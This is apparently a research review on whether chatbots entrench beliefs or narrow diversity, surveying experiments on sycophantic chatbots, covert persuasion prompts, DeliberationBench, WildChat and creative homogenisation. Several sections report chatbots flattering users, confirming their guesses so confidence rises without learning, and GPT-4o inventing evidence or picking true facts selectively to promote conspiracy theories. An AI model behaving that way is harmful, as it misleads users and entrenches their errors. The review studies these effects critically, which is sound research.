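The study by Velez and colleagues is good evidence against the fear that a company could quietly change millions of people's politics by adding a few lines to a chatbot's instructions. The researchers chose a topic on which views should be easy to shift, paid people to use the service and added features to create openings for persuasion, yet the shift was only 0.034 SD. They expect even smaller effects on subjects where people already have firm views. Users whose chatbot had the hidden instruction were also more likely to say that it felt biased and was trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or continue using it. A company that pushed harder would probably lose more of its users' goodwill.

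The experiment is much weaker evidence about lock-in in general. It covered one subject for eight weeks. The researchers changed only the models' instructions, which they deliberately kept mild, and did not train the models to be more persuasive, although a determined company could. Participants also knew that they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material. Small effects on many subjects could add up to a much larger effect over several years, but outsiders would more easily catch a chatbot that slanted its answers on many subjects.

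The biggest gap is that the chatbot always argued *against* what people believed. In the theory of accidental lock-in, chatbots do harm by repeating people's own beliefs back to them with added confidence. A chatbot that agrees with its users doesn't have to wait for a relevant topic, because users bring up their views themselves. They would also be less likely to find it biased. Its reach and dose could both be far higher than in the basic income experiment, without any hidden instruction.

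The follow-up studies provide only slight evidence on this. Half of the chatbots in the polarization experiment agreed with the participant, and Kim and colleagues found no sign that these participants ended up with more extreme views than the rest. But each participant had only one conversation, of at most four exchanges. Opinion scales also measure this kind of change poorly, since someone who already rates a policy 90 out of 100 can rise by only ten points. A field experiment on agreement would have to measure how confident people are and how they respond to good evidence against their view, then repeat both measurements months after they stopped using the chatbot.

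## How can harmful hardening of views be told from legitimate change of mind?

When a conversation with a chatbot leaves someone more certain of their view, the chatbot may have flattered them or given them good reasons. A confidence scale shows the same rise in both cases.

A measure of harmful influence needs a standard of good influence, because a chatbot should sometimes change a user's mind. If a benchmark treated every change of view as harm, the best score would go to a chatbot that never changed anyone's mind. Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, warn that rewarding models for this might lead them to keep users from changing their minds even when the users want to. If a man who has heard that vaccines cause autism asks a chatbot whether it is true, a good answer should change his mind, and a chatbot that leaves his belief alone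 helps to entrench a mistake. Penalising only increases in certainty doesn't work either, because a woman who is 70% sure that vaccines don't cause autism ought to be more certain once she has seen the evidence.

### What agreeable chatbots do to people's views

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people. In the first, Americans discussed gun control with GPT-4o. Some talked to a version told to validate their opinion, some to a version that questioned it, and some to the model without special instructions. A control group chatted about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and three other topics: abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

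*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that an agreeable chatbot raised the extremity of people's attitudes by 2.68 percentage points and their certainty by 4.04. A questioning chatbot lowered extremity by 2.28 points, and a model without special instructions had no significant effect on extremity. These shifts are small, and the researchers measured them right after a short conversation.

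The third experiment described in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) separated agreement from information. Some chatbots supported their agreement or disagreement with facts, and others offered none. When the chatbots gave facts, people held more extreme views after talking to the agreeable one than to the disagreeable one. Without facts, this difference disappeared. One-sided information seems to have hardened people's views, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. A benchmark that counted compliments in a model's answers would therefore miss most of the effect.

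*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied personal quarrels. In its most realistic experiment, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. On seven-point scales, people with the endorsing chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship than people with the disapproving one. In two other experiments, 1,605 people imagined facing a dilemma as the person Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. The endorsing answer made them feel 1.5 to 2 points more in the right.

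The comparison had no neutral chatbot, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from endorsement and how much from criticism. The researchers found that people often took neutral replies as approval. The experiment on real conflicts also had no outside verdict on who was to blame, and some participants may have been right not to apologise.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to an agreeable, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. The researchers used a second model call to remove leftover approval from the neutral chatbot's answers. Participants with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal problems over three weeks. The researchers chose situations in which uncritical approval might do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

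After three weeks, people who used the agreeable chatbot were no less humble about their opinions than people who used the neutral one (a difference of 0.01 SD). They also felt no more certain of their views after each conversation, although they felt more certain than people who used the challenging chatbot. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, a single agreeable conversation did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less.

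The agreeable chatbot did affect people's relationships. Its users were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale) and became nearly as inclined to ask the chatbot for advice as to ask friends and family. They didn't spend less time with other people, but if they stopped bringing their problems to friends, they would hear less from some of the people most likely to disagree with them. The final survey came at the end of the three weeks, so it is unknown whether these changes last after people stop using the chatbot.

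### When agreement brings people closer together

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found an effect that most experts did not expect. Each of their 1,500 participants made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give a stranger and where the stock market was heading. They first stated which way they were leaning. Before deciding, they chatted with an ordinary model, chatted with a model instructed to be more agreeable, or had no chat.

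The ordinary model was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they would have without the chat. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had predicted that the chatbot would push such people further apart. The more agreeable version weakened the convergence but still didn't drive people apart compared with no chat.

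Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery, discount it, and learn from the rest. This fits their finding that people who used AI at least weekly converged more than others. The difference from the political experiments may also come from the subject matter, since people choosing an investment in an unfamiliar task have more to learn and less to defend than most Americans discussing abortion. For ordinary models, the results are fairly similar, because Rathje and colleagues found no significant rise in extremity without special instructions. The evidence for hardening is much stronger when researchers have told the chatbot to agree with users.

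People in the decision experiment also became more confident that they had chosen well. On tasks with a correct answer, their accuracy improved by 0.12 SD, so at least some of the added confidence was justified.

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, by contrast, confidence rose while people learned almost nothing. In the experiment, 557 people tried to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, they stated a guess and their confidence in it, and GPT-5.1 gave them further examples between rounds. If someone guesses "increases by two", the sequence 8-10-12 can't reveal the mistake because it fits both that guess and the real rule, whereas 2-8-14 would.

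When the examples were random even numbers, 29.5% of people found the rule. Only 5.9% did with the ordinary chatbot, similar to the 8.4% with a chatbot instructed to confirm their guesses. The two chatbots also raised people's confidence by about the same amount.

The two experiments can separate learning from false confidence only because some of their tasks had right answers. Without those answers, the other common measures, diversity and extremity, are as ambiguous as certainty. A measure of diversity would count the convergence in the decision experiment as a loss, although people made better decisions. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), people judging factual claims moved towards the ends of the scale after seeing an AI's answer, and in 21% of cases they switched to its side. A measure of extremity would count the movement towards the ends as hardening, even when the evidence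 for a claim is conclusive and people should hold an extreme view.

Asking users whether the influence was good doesn't help much. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people rated the quality of the endorsing answers 9% to 15% higher. Rathje and colleagues found that people saw agreeable chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased.

### DeliberationBench: comparing chatbots with organised debate

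Another approach is to compare how chatbots change people's minds with a method that most people accept as fair. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polling, which James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens on a set of policy proposals. The participants then read balanced briefing materials, discuss the proposals in small groups and question experts who disagree with each other, before taking the survey again. The change in average opinion estimates how the public's views would shift if people had time to study the proposals.

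Hewitt and colleagues took their standard from four American polls with 2,460 participants in total. Three were part of the America in One Room series and covered taxes and benefits (2019), climate and energy (2021) and democratic reform (2022). The fourth, Meta's Community Forum (2023), covered how AI chatbots should behave. The four polls supplied 65 proposals on 12 topics, such as giving every adult $1,000 a month.

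The researchers then recruited 4,088 other Americans and asked each to rate the proposals in one topic from 0 to 10. Each person talked to one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three-quarters discussed their assigned topic and the rest discussed travel. The travel group was important because half of the topics were about chatbots, and merely using one might change someone's opinion of them. The models had no instructions to persuade. Conversations on the policy topics lasted ten minutes on average. Participants then rated the proposals again.

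For each proposal, Hewitt and colleagues compared the average shift after the conversations with the average shift in the original poll. The two tended to go in the same direction for both the America in One Room proposals (p = 0.02) and the chatbot proposals (p = 0.01). The researchers found no such link in the travel group, but that group was about a third the size of the other, so its averages were noisier and any link was harder to detect.

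The spread of people's answers, measured by standard deviation, fell by 0.13 points in the polls, but after the chatbot conversations it rose by 0.11 points for the America in One Room proposals and by 0.10 for the proposals about chatbots. The polls also narrowed the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican by 0.31 points, while the conversations left it almost unchanged (it rose by 0.03, a difference that could easily be due to chance).

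A deliberative poll and a chatbot can move a group's average opinion in the same direction while one narrows disagreement and the other widens it. Suppose half of a group rates a proposal 4 and the other half rates it 6, for an average of 5. After the poll, the halves might rate it 5.5 and 6.5. After talking to the chatbot, they might rate it 4.5 and 7.5. The average rises to 6 in both cases, but the gap between the halves shrinks from two points to one after the poll and grows to three after the chatbot.

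Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy might explain the wider spread of answers, since a chatbot is more likely to agree with its user than a fellow citizen with opposing views is, but they didn't test this. The spread increased significantly from before the conversations to after them (p < 0.01), but the difference from the travel group was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). This result is too weak to show that chatbots polarise people, but it justifies repeating the measurement with a larger control group.

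### Is agreement with a deliberative poll the right standard?

This standard is attractive because people can accept it without agreeing on the answer. A supporter and an opponent of nuclear power might both consider a balanced debate fair, whichever way it moves opinion. But someone still has to choose the briefing materials and the experts, and Hewitt and colleagues concede that nobody can do this from a completely neutral position. They also note that the method comes from Western liberal democracy and that all their data are American. Organisers have run deliberative polls in about 50 other countries, and data from these could show whether the results hold there.

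Polls also go out of date, so using this standard for long would require new ones regularly. The researchers left out immigration, among other subjects, because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll. Each poll is also a single event with a few hundred people, and a different random sample might have changed its views differently.

A chatbot might also do better than the poll, for example by telling people something important that the briefing materials left out. Dale and colleagues therefore treat a zero or negative correlation with the polls as a reason to investigate, but don't treat perfect agreement as the goal. A chatbot might also move people the way the poll did by using bad arguments. Dale and colleagues recommend running DeliberationBench alongside tests of whether models give people accurate information and represent different viewpoints fairly.

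A deliberative poll could also miss lock-in, because it measures what a society thinks after careful discussion among its own members, with its own experts, and some mistakes would survive that discussion. A poll in 1750 might well have moved people towards milder treatment of slaves but left them in favour of slavery. A chatbot that reproduced those results would score well while helping to preserve the error. Repeating the polls every few years would help only if something else had changed opinion in the meantime.

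### Is movement towards the truth enough?

Where the answer is known, a researcher can tell learning from harm by checking whether people got closer to it. The Brier score, on which lower is better, is a simple measure of this. If someone's confidence in a claim rises from 60% to 80%, their score improves from 0.16 to 0.04 if the claim is true, but worsens from 0.36 to 0.64 if it is false.

A benchmark should score what people end up believing, because accurate statements can mislead. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans each name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A model then argued for or against it. When GPT-4o was allowed to invent evidence, it raised belief by 11.9 points out of 100 when arguing for the theory, about as much as it lowered belief when arguing against it (12.9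 points).

When GPT-4o was told to use only accurate arguments, it still lowered belief by 11 points when it argued against the theory, but raised it by only 4.6 points when it argued in favour. This was partly because it sometimes ended up arguing against the theory it was supposed to promote. Only 5.9% of its claims for the theories were clearly false, so the remaining effect shows that a model can mislead people by selecting true facts and leaving out their context. Such a conversation would score well on a test that checked each sentence separately.

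Many of the questions that matter for lock-in, such as whether parents may hit their children, have no agreed answer, so researchers can't compute a Brier score for them. Even on factual questions, researchers have to rely on current expert opinion, which might itself be the mistake that is becoming locked in. Forecasts avoid this problem because events eventually settle them, and artificial tasks with a hidden rule avoid it because the researcher knows the rule. But a chatbot that helps people find number rules may not help them think about moral questions such as abortion.

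People can also reach the truth by luck, or by deferring to a chatbot that happens to be right. They would score well on the truth standard, which measures whether their current beliefs are true, but they might still hold on to those beliefs if the evidence changed. The standard therefore doesn't measure entrenchment, which depends on whether people can still change their minds.

### Testing whether people still respond to evidence

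The third standard is continued openness to counter-evidence. It matches the definition of entrenchment more closely than the others do, and researchers can apply it without deciding which side is right. One way to run the test would be:

1. Ask people how confident they are in a claim that they lean towards believing.
2. Randomly assign half of them to discuss it with the chatbot, and the other half to discuss travel.
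3. Give half of each group strong, genuine evidence against the claim, and the others a text on an unrelated subject.
4. Ask everyone for their confidence again.

The effect of the evidence in each group is the difference in belief between people who read it and people who didn't. If this effect is smaller among people who discussed the claim with the chatbot, the conversation has made them less responsive to the evidence.

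Comparing drops in percentage points would give the wrong answer, because the chatbot may also have changed people's starting confidence. Suppose the travel group is 70% confident before reading the evidence and the chatbot group is 90% confident. The evidence is four times as likely if the claim is false, so Bayes' rule divides everyone's odds by four. The travel group should fall to 37% and the chatbot group to 69%. Those are drops of 33 and 21 points, but both are correct responses to the evidence. If the chatbot group instead stops at 80%, its odds have fallen from nine to one to four to one, and the sign of entrenchment is that it has divided them by only 2.25.

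Nobody appears to have run the full test, though Costello and colleagues came closest. In their first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.6 points. Participants then learned that the AI might have misled them, and a second chatbot rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to about six points below its starting level.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't compare people's openness with that of a control group. Nobody who had been left unpersuaded received the same correction, so we can't tell how far it would have moved them. A warning that a chatbot has lied is also much stronger than the evidence people usually encounter, and the beliefs it overturned were only minutes old. In the last experiment, people whose chatbot had argued against the theory also received a correction, and their new doubts survived it. But the two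 groups' corrections differed, because the second chatbot responded to whatever false claims the first one had made.

Other researchers have measured parts of openness. *Generative Echo Chamber?*, a 2024 experiment on AI search, had 115 people research a controversial topic with either ordinary web search or a chatbot. The participants then rated two new articles, one supporting their original view and one opposing it, for agreement, trust and extremeness. These ratings measure how people receive an opposing argument, but not how much it changes their confidence. *Just the Facts* (2026) includes a questionnaire on open-minded thinking, which 623 people answered about 12 days after an experiment on conspiracy beliefs. Those whom a chatbot had tried to talk out of their belief scored almost the same as the control group (4.13 against 4.08 on a six-point scale). But people's descriptions of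 their own open-mindedness may not match how they treat evidence.

### Can someone be too open?

A person who gives way to every argument would appear open-minded on this test. To detect this, researchers could give another group a weak argument against the claim. Ideally, participants would respond a lot to the strong evidence and only a little to the weak argument. If a chatbot increased both responses equally, it would have made people more suggestible, which is a different problem from entrenchment.

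A smaller response to the evidence can also be reasonable. The chatbot may have already told people about the evidence, so they should not count it twice, or it may have given them good reason to distrust the source. Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing evidence that is new to participants and checking the transcripts to see whether the chatbot mentioned it. On moral questions, the comparison with the travel group still shows whether the chatbot reduced people's response, but not whether either group responded as much as it should have.

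Participants in an experiment have to read the counter-evidence, which people can avoid in ordinary life. The AI search experiment found signs of such avoidance. With the chatbots, the share of searches favouring the user's existing view exceeded the share opposing it by about 15 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points with web search. A fuller test would let some participants choose what to read after the conversation and record whether they picked anything opposing their view.

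A chatbot could encourage that choice without disagreeing more often. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) distinguishes deferring to a user's opinion from showing a willingness to engage with it, for example by acknowledging a point before challenging it. It cites experiments in which AI that combined this manner with active listening made people humbler about their own views and more willing to engage with opponents. A benchmark that penalised all warmth towards the user would therefore penalise some behaviour that keeps people open to other views.

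The counter-evidence test is the best of the three for measuring entrenchment itself, but openness to correction does not make a belief true, and someone who would readily accept a correction may never come across one. The truth standard is therefore still needed for questions with known answers. For policy questions without known answers, a comparison with deliberative polls can at least flag a chatbot that moves people in an unexpected direction.

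## Can a loss of diversity across many users be detected?

A chatbot can make a population's ideas more alike while barely changing any one person's. Suppose it moves everyone's answer to a question a tenth of the way towards the average. Someone who started one standard deviation above the average would move down by 0.1 standard deviations, which they would probably never notice. An experiment that reported only the average change would show no effect, because the rises and falls would cancel out. But the spread of answers would shrink by 10%, and a comparison of about 700 people who used the chatbot with 700 who didn't would probably detect this.

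Opinions become less varied because the chatbot pulls everyone towards the same point. If it moved everyone the same distance in the same direction, the average opinion would shift but opinions would stay as varied as before.

When people either use an AI's idea or don't, the loss of diversity grows faster than the number of users. Suppose everyone in a town would think of a different name for a new park, but a chatbot suggests the same name to all its users and they accept it. If 10% of the town uses the chatbot, about one pair of people in 100 will propose the same name. If half the town uses it, one pair in four will. A trial in which only a small share of people use the chatbot could therefore make the problem look negligible. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) reports that as more people adopt the same AI agent, the quality of each person's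 work rises and the diversity of the whole group's work falls.

### The WildChat study

The second half of *The Lock-in Hypothesis* is the main attempt to detect diversity loss in ordinary chatbot use. Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, a public collection of conversations from a website that gave people free access to OpenAI's models if they agreed to have what they wrote shared. The version they used has 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users over 12 months. They removed 97,809 conversations that began with the same 75 characters as more than 75 others, since most came from software using the site as a free service.

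They then arranged everything people talked about into a tree:

1. A small Llama model listed the concepts that each conversation mentioned or implied, such as "climate change" or "prenatal checkup". This produced 5,446,744 concepts.
2. An embedding model converted each concept into a list of 256 numbers, with similar numbers for concepts of similar meaning.
3. A clustering algorithm grouped neighbouring concepts into small clusters and those into larger ones, up to a root that contains everything.
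4. GPT-4o-mini picked out the 2.5% of concepts most closely connected with morality, politics or religion. Qiu and colleagues call these value-laden, and most of their tests use only these.

The study tested whether the concepts in users' messages become less diverse over time, and whether the trend in diversity turns downward whenever a new version of the model, trained on newer human data, replaces the old one. The second hypothesis matters more for the theory because only it concerns what models learn from people.

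### Lineage diversity and other measures

A simple count of topics would treat "abortion" and "abortion law" as no more alike than "abortion" and "football". Qiu and colleagues therefore devised lineage diversity, which uses the position of concepts in the tree:

D = (log |T| − log E[ |T| / |B| ]) / log |T|

Here |T| is the number of concepts in the whole tree. For two concepts drawn at random from users' messages, B is the smallest branch that contains both, and |B| is the number of concepts in that branch. E is the average over all such pairs.

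If a tree has 10,000 concepts and every pair meets in a branch of 100, then |T|/|B| is 100. In base 10, log 10,000 is 4 and log 100 is 2, so D = (4 − 2)/4 = 0.5. D would be 1 if every pair met only at the root, and 0 if every message contained the same single concept.

The formula averages the ratios before taking the logarithm, which makes it extremely sensitive to exact repeats. Suppose 99% of pairs meet only at the root, so users' concerns cover the whole tree, but the other 1% are pairs of identical concepts. The identical pairs have a ratio of 10,000, the average is about 101, and D is again 0.5. The same score can therefore describe users who all talk about one small part of the tree and users who talk about everything but sometimes mention the same concept. This sensitivity may explain why, across all concepts, diversity among GPT-3.5 users fell over the year when copied messages were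 included but rose when they were removed.

Other measures capture different things:

| Measure | What it calculates | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Topic entropy | How evenly messages are spread over separate topics | Whether two topics are closely related |
| Effective number | The number of equally common topics that would give the same entropy | Whether one topic dominates or several share the lead |
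| Jaccard distance | The share of two conversations' combined topics that they don't have in common | Whether two topics are closely related |
| Average pairwise similarity | How close two texts are in meaning, on average | Whether the texts share an idea or only a subject and style |

For example, if one conversation covers abortion, law and religion and another covers abortion, law and medicine, they share two of four topics, so their Jaccard distance is 0.5.

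### What happened when the model changed

WildChat had usable data around three version changes, two for GPT-3.5 Turbo and one for GPT-4. For each one, Qiu and colleagues fitted one curve to diversity before the switch and another after it, then tested whether the slope changed at that date. This method, called a regression kink design, relies on most other influences changing gradually, so that a sudden change in slope suggests the new version caused it.

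The trend in the main measure, the lineage diversity of value-laden concepts, turned significantly downward at all three changes. But at the second GPT-3.5 change, diversity fell significantly in only two of the six combinations of measure and filter, and topic entropy rose slightly (p = 0.06).

The results for the first hypothesis were mixed. Over the whole period, value-laden diversity fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. Qiu and colleagues suggest the rise may come from users finding more ways to use the models.

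They also ran regressions that followed the same people over time, using the most active 1% of users and controlling for language, date, conversation length and other factors. In all six, estimated diversity was lower after version changes, but only the drops in topic entropy (p = 0.035) and Jaccard distance (p = 0.030) were statistically significant. Neither would remain significant under a strict correction for six tests, which would require a p-value below about 0.008. The main measure, with data from 181 users, gave p = 0.07. These regressions test for a step down in diversity after each change instead of a steeper decline.

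Qiu and colleagues call their evidence early-stage, which seems right. The three downward turns are interesting, but the per-user regressions better account for changes in who was using the site, and those regressions gave weaker results.

### What else could explain the drops?

One possible explanation is that different people are using the site. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) studied about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024 and compared them with users in a newer, larger release of WildChat. Copilot users as a group changed a great deal over six months, but individual users hardly did. Most of the change came from newcomers whose habits were already different when they joined. If a new model version attracts different users, the site's average will shift even if nobody has changed their mind.

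People also changed what they used the models for. In the WildChat data up to August 2024, Hicke and Tomlinson found that requests to write a text grew from 23% to 55% of conversations, while simple factual questions fell from 32% to 17%. A shift this large could easily change the mix of concepts. WildChat's users are also unusual. Hicke and Tomlinson found that they most resemble the heaviest Copilot users and that much of the later data comes from automated requests, although Qiu and colleagues describe WildChat as free of self-selection.

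Access to the models is a further problem. Visitors to the site could choose between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and GPT-4 was unavailable from July to November 2023. If people with harder or more specialised tasks moved to GPT-4, diversity could change in both groups at once. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) found that 246 WildChat users had settled into habitual phrasing with GPT-3.5, but that their phrasing became much more varied again after they switched to GPT-4. So switching models can affect how people write for reasons unrelated to their beliefs.

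Even a real drop in diversity at a version change wouldn't show that a feedback loop caused it. A new version might refuse more political requests, or answer so fully that people ask fewer follow-up questions. Users' messages would then change within days, whether or not the new version had learned anything from their earlier messages.

Random assignment would solve most of these problems. A company could give half its users the new version and keep the other half on the old one for a few months. Qiu and colleagues point out that AI companies are best placed to run such an experiment, but that outsiders could build a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for randomly chosen volunteers.

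### Prompts are not beliefs

A deeper limitation is that the WildChat measures record what people write about, not what they think. A student who asks for an essay against abortion and a campaigner who asks for a speech in favour of it both contribute the concept "abortion". If every user came to hold the same view of abortion but kept asking about it in connection with different laws, countries and religions, lineage diversity might not fall. But it might fall sharply in an election year because everybody was arguing about the same three issues.

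Some of the concepts also don't come from the users. The instructions for extracting them include an example in which someone asks what "reality shifting" is and whether any government has studied it. The sample answer lists "conspiracy theory" as a related concept, although the user never mentioned one.

Different measures of the same people can also give different results. Zhu and colleagues compared how users phrased their opening requests in 139,535 WildChat conversations. Each user settled on two to four ways of asking within about five conversations, but users did not grow more alike. The average distance between two users' phrasing stayed at about 0.156, compared with 0.08 to 0.11 between one user's successive requests. This is evidence against a loss of diversity across users, but only in how they phrase requests.

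The difference between individual users and the population is even clearer in the Copilot data. Users' conversations covered about 10% to 30% fewer purposes and subjects in the last quarter of their use than in the first. Yet the population's mix of purposes became more even, as simple factual questions fell from 62% of conversations to 49%. The chance that two random conversations had the same purpose fell from a little over 40% to about 30%. Unlike Copilot users, less active WildChat users tried more kinds of task over time.

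Nobody appears to have repeated the version-change test on newer data. WildChat now runs to July 2025, so researchers could repeat it, but they would first have to remove the automated requests.

### How alike are the models' answers?

Researchers can measure the variety of models' answers much more easily than the variety of people's beliefs. If all models give everyone nearly the same answer, the models could at least make people's beliefs more similar.

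In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from every model to each of 100 open-ended requests from real users, such as a request for a motto for a social media page. They measured similarity on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning and values near 0 mean unrelated. Answers from a single model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from Alibaba produced the same motto word for word.

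These numbers are hard to interpret without a suitable comparison, as Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) showed in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* Answers to different requests have a similarity of only about 0.11 because they are about different things. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes this figure as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the *same* request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These answers had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of pairs exceeded 0.8.

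Some convergence remains after this correction. In one of the original tests, 61% of answer pairs exceeded 0.8, which is two to three times the rate for answers with different ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers included a river. But time was one of the least varied of their 12 topics. People have also compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may be faithfully reproducing a human habit.

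Deciding this requires human answers to the same requests. Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, describes such a comparison by Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett, who gave the same verbal creativity tests to 22 chatbots and 102 people. The chatbots did about as well as the average person or slightly better, but their answers were much more alike than the people's. This is better evidence than a similarity score alone, although listing uses for a paperclip is very different from forming a moral belief.

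Asking for originality helps only partly. Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompts such as "You are a poet known for startling, unexpected imagery" made the answers more varied and the most common idea less dominant, but did not significantly increase the number of distinct ideas. *IDEAFix* (2026) found that some prompts made individual ideas more novel, but that different models' proposals still clustered around digital technology. A benchmark should therefore count distinct ideas as well as measure similarity, and use the instructions that a product's users actually get.

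### Do people's own ideas become more alike?

Most experiments on loss of diversity have compared creative work by people with and without AI. In an early one, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), some writers were given story ideas from a language model. Readers rated their stories more highly, but the stories were more similar to one another. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 results from 19 such studies and found a small but statistically significant loss of diversity, which publication bias did not explain. A conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an effect of 0.33 SD.

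The size of the effect depends on the task. de Rooij and Biskjaer found a stronger effect when people had to solve a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport, than when they had almost complete freedom. The most extreme example in *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) is from toy design, where only 6% of ideas produced with ChatGPT had no close match among the others, compared with 100% of the ideas people had on their own.

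A few studies checked whether the loss of diversity lasts after people stop using the tool. In *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024), people who had used ChatGPT for creative tasks did another task without it 30 days later. By then they were no more creative than the control group, but their ideas were still more alike. de Rooij and Biskjaer also found signs of persistence, though from only a few studies. These findings are the closest this research comes to lock-in, because they suggest that a group's ideas can stay less diverse even after the tool's benefit is gone. They don't show entrenchment, since nobody tried to get these people to think differently.

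Evidence from outside the laboratory also suggests a loss of diversity but is harder to interpret. In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues compared essays from 372,793 college applicants, some written before ChatGPT's release in 2022 and some after. The later essays used more varied words but expressed more similar ideas. Readers rated them as more creative, apparently because of the vocabulary. A benchmark that measured only word choice would have shown a gain in diversity. Other things also changed for applicants after 2022, but the researchers found the same pattern in three controlled experiments.

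*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) cites a study in which researchers who used AI had three to five times as much output and as many citations, while science as a whole came to cover a narrower range of topics. Scientists weren't randomly assigned to use AI, so part of the difference may come from which scientists and fields adopted it.

Almost all of these studies measure ideas, stories or style. They make it plausible that chatbots could also narrow the range of people's beliefs, but people adopt moral views less casually than ideas for a toy.

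### Telling shared error from agreement on the truth

Diversity also falls when people learn something, so a benchmark needs a way to tell the two cases apart. For questions with a numerical answer, a simple identity helps:

squared error of the group's average = average squared error of its members − variance of their guesses

Suppose the right answer is 50 and three people guess 30, 50 and 70. A chatbot then gives its own answer, and each person moves halfway towards it.

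| Case | Guesses | Members' average squared error | Variance | Squared error of the group's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 30, 50, 70 | 267 | 267 | 0 |
| Chatbot answers 50 | 40, 50, 60 | 67 | 67 | 0 |
| Chatbot answers 60 | 45, 55, 65 | 92 | 67 | 25 |

Variance falls by the same amount whether the chatbot gives the right answer or the wrong one, so a measure of variety alone can't distinguish the two cases. Members also become more accurate on average in both cases. The harm from the wrong answer appears only in the group's average, which was correct before and is now off by five. Checking only each user's accuracy would therefore make the chatbot appear helpful even when it gave the wrong answer.

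When nobody knows the right answer to a question, researchers could randomly assign people to chatbots that differ on it. If one chatbot's users converge on 40 and another's on 60, at least one group is wrong. If both groups converge on the same answer, that is some evidence that the answer is right. This holds only if the chatbots reached their answers independently, because models with similar training may share a mistake.

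It also matters when people converge. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) draws on research showing that groups solve problems better if members come up with candidate solutions independently before settling on one. A study could record what people think before they consult a chatbot, then check whether people with good minority answers still hold them afterward. If they drop those answers without hearing any evidence against them, the group has probably agreed too early.

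Personalised assistants could entrench people's views without lowering any of these measures of variety. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) models how people's writing changes when they use a shared or personalised assistant. Depending on the arrangement, writers either converge on one style or each settle into their own. If beliefs behave the same way, a population in which each person is stuck with a different view would still look diverse.

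Finally, researchers need to know how varied people's views would be without AI, and this is becoming hard to measure. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three of the prompts as a baseline, but could not use the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

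## How could effects on institutions be measured?

An organisation can get stuck with a language model even if nobody's beliefs have changed. Suppose a city's housing office uses a model to decide who gets help with rent. Five years later, the staff want to make these decisions themselves again. But the clerks who knew how have retired, the office's rules refer to a score that only the model produces, and the contract has four years left. A survey of beliefs would not detect this problem. Rules, lost skills, contracts and delegated decisions make the arrangement hard to reverse, so they need to be measured separately from beliefs.

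### Why persistence alone doesn't show lock-in

Economists call a process path dependent when early events, some of them accidental, decide where a market or an organisation ends up. In the 1980s, Paul David and Brian Arthur explained how path dependence could keep an inferior product in use. Their main mechanism was increasing returns, in which a product becomes more valuable as more people use it.

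Suppose two office programs compete for 10,000 users. Program A is worth 10 points to a user on its own merits and B is worth 12, and each gains a point for every 1,000 people who use it. If A came out first and already has 5,000 users, it is worth 15 points to the next buyer, while B is worth 12, so every new buyer picks A. Once all 10,000 people use A, each gets 20 points, although each would get 22 if everyone used B. Nobody switches alone, because a lone user of B would get only about 12.

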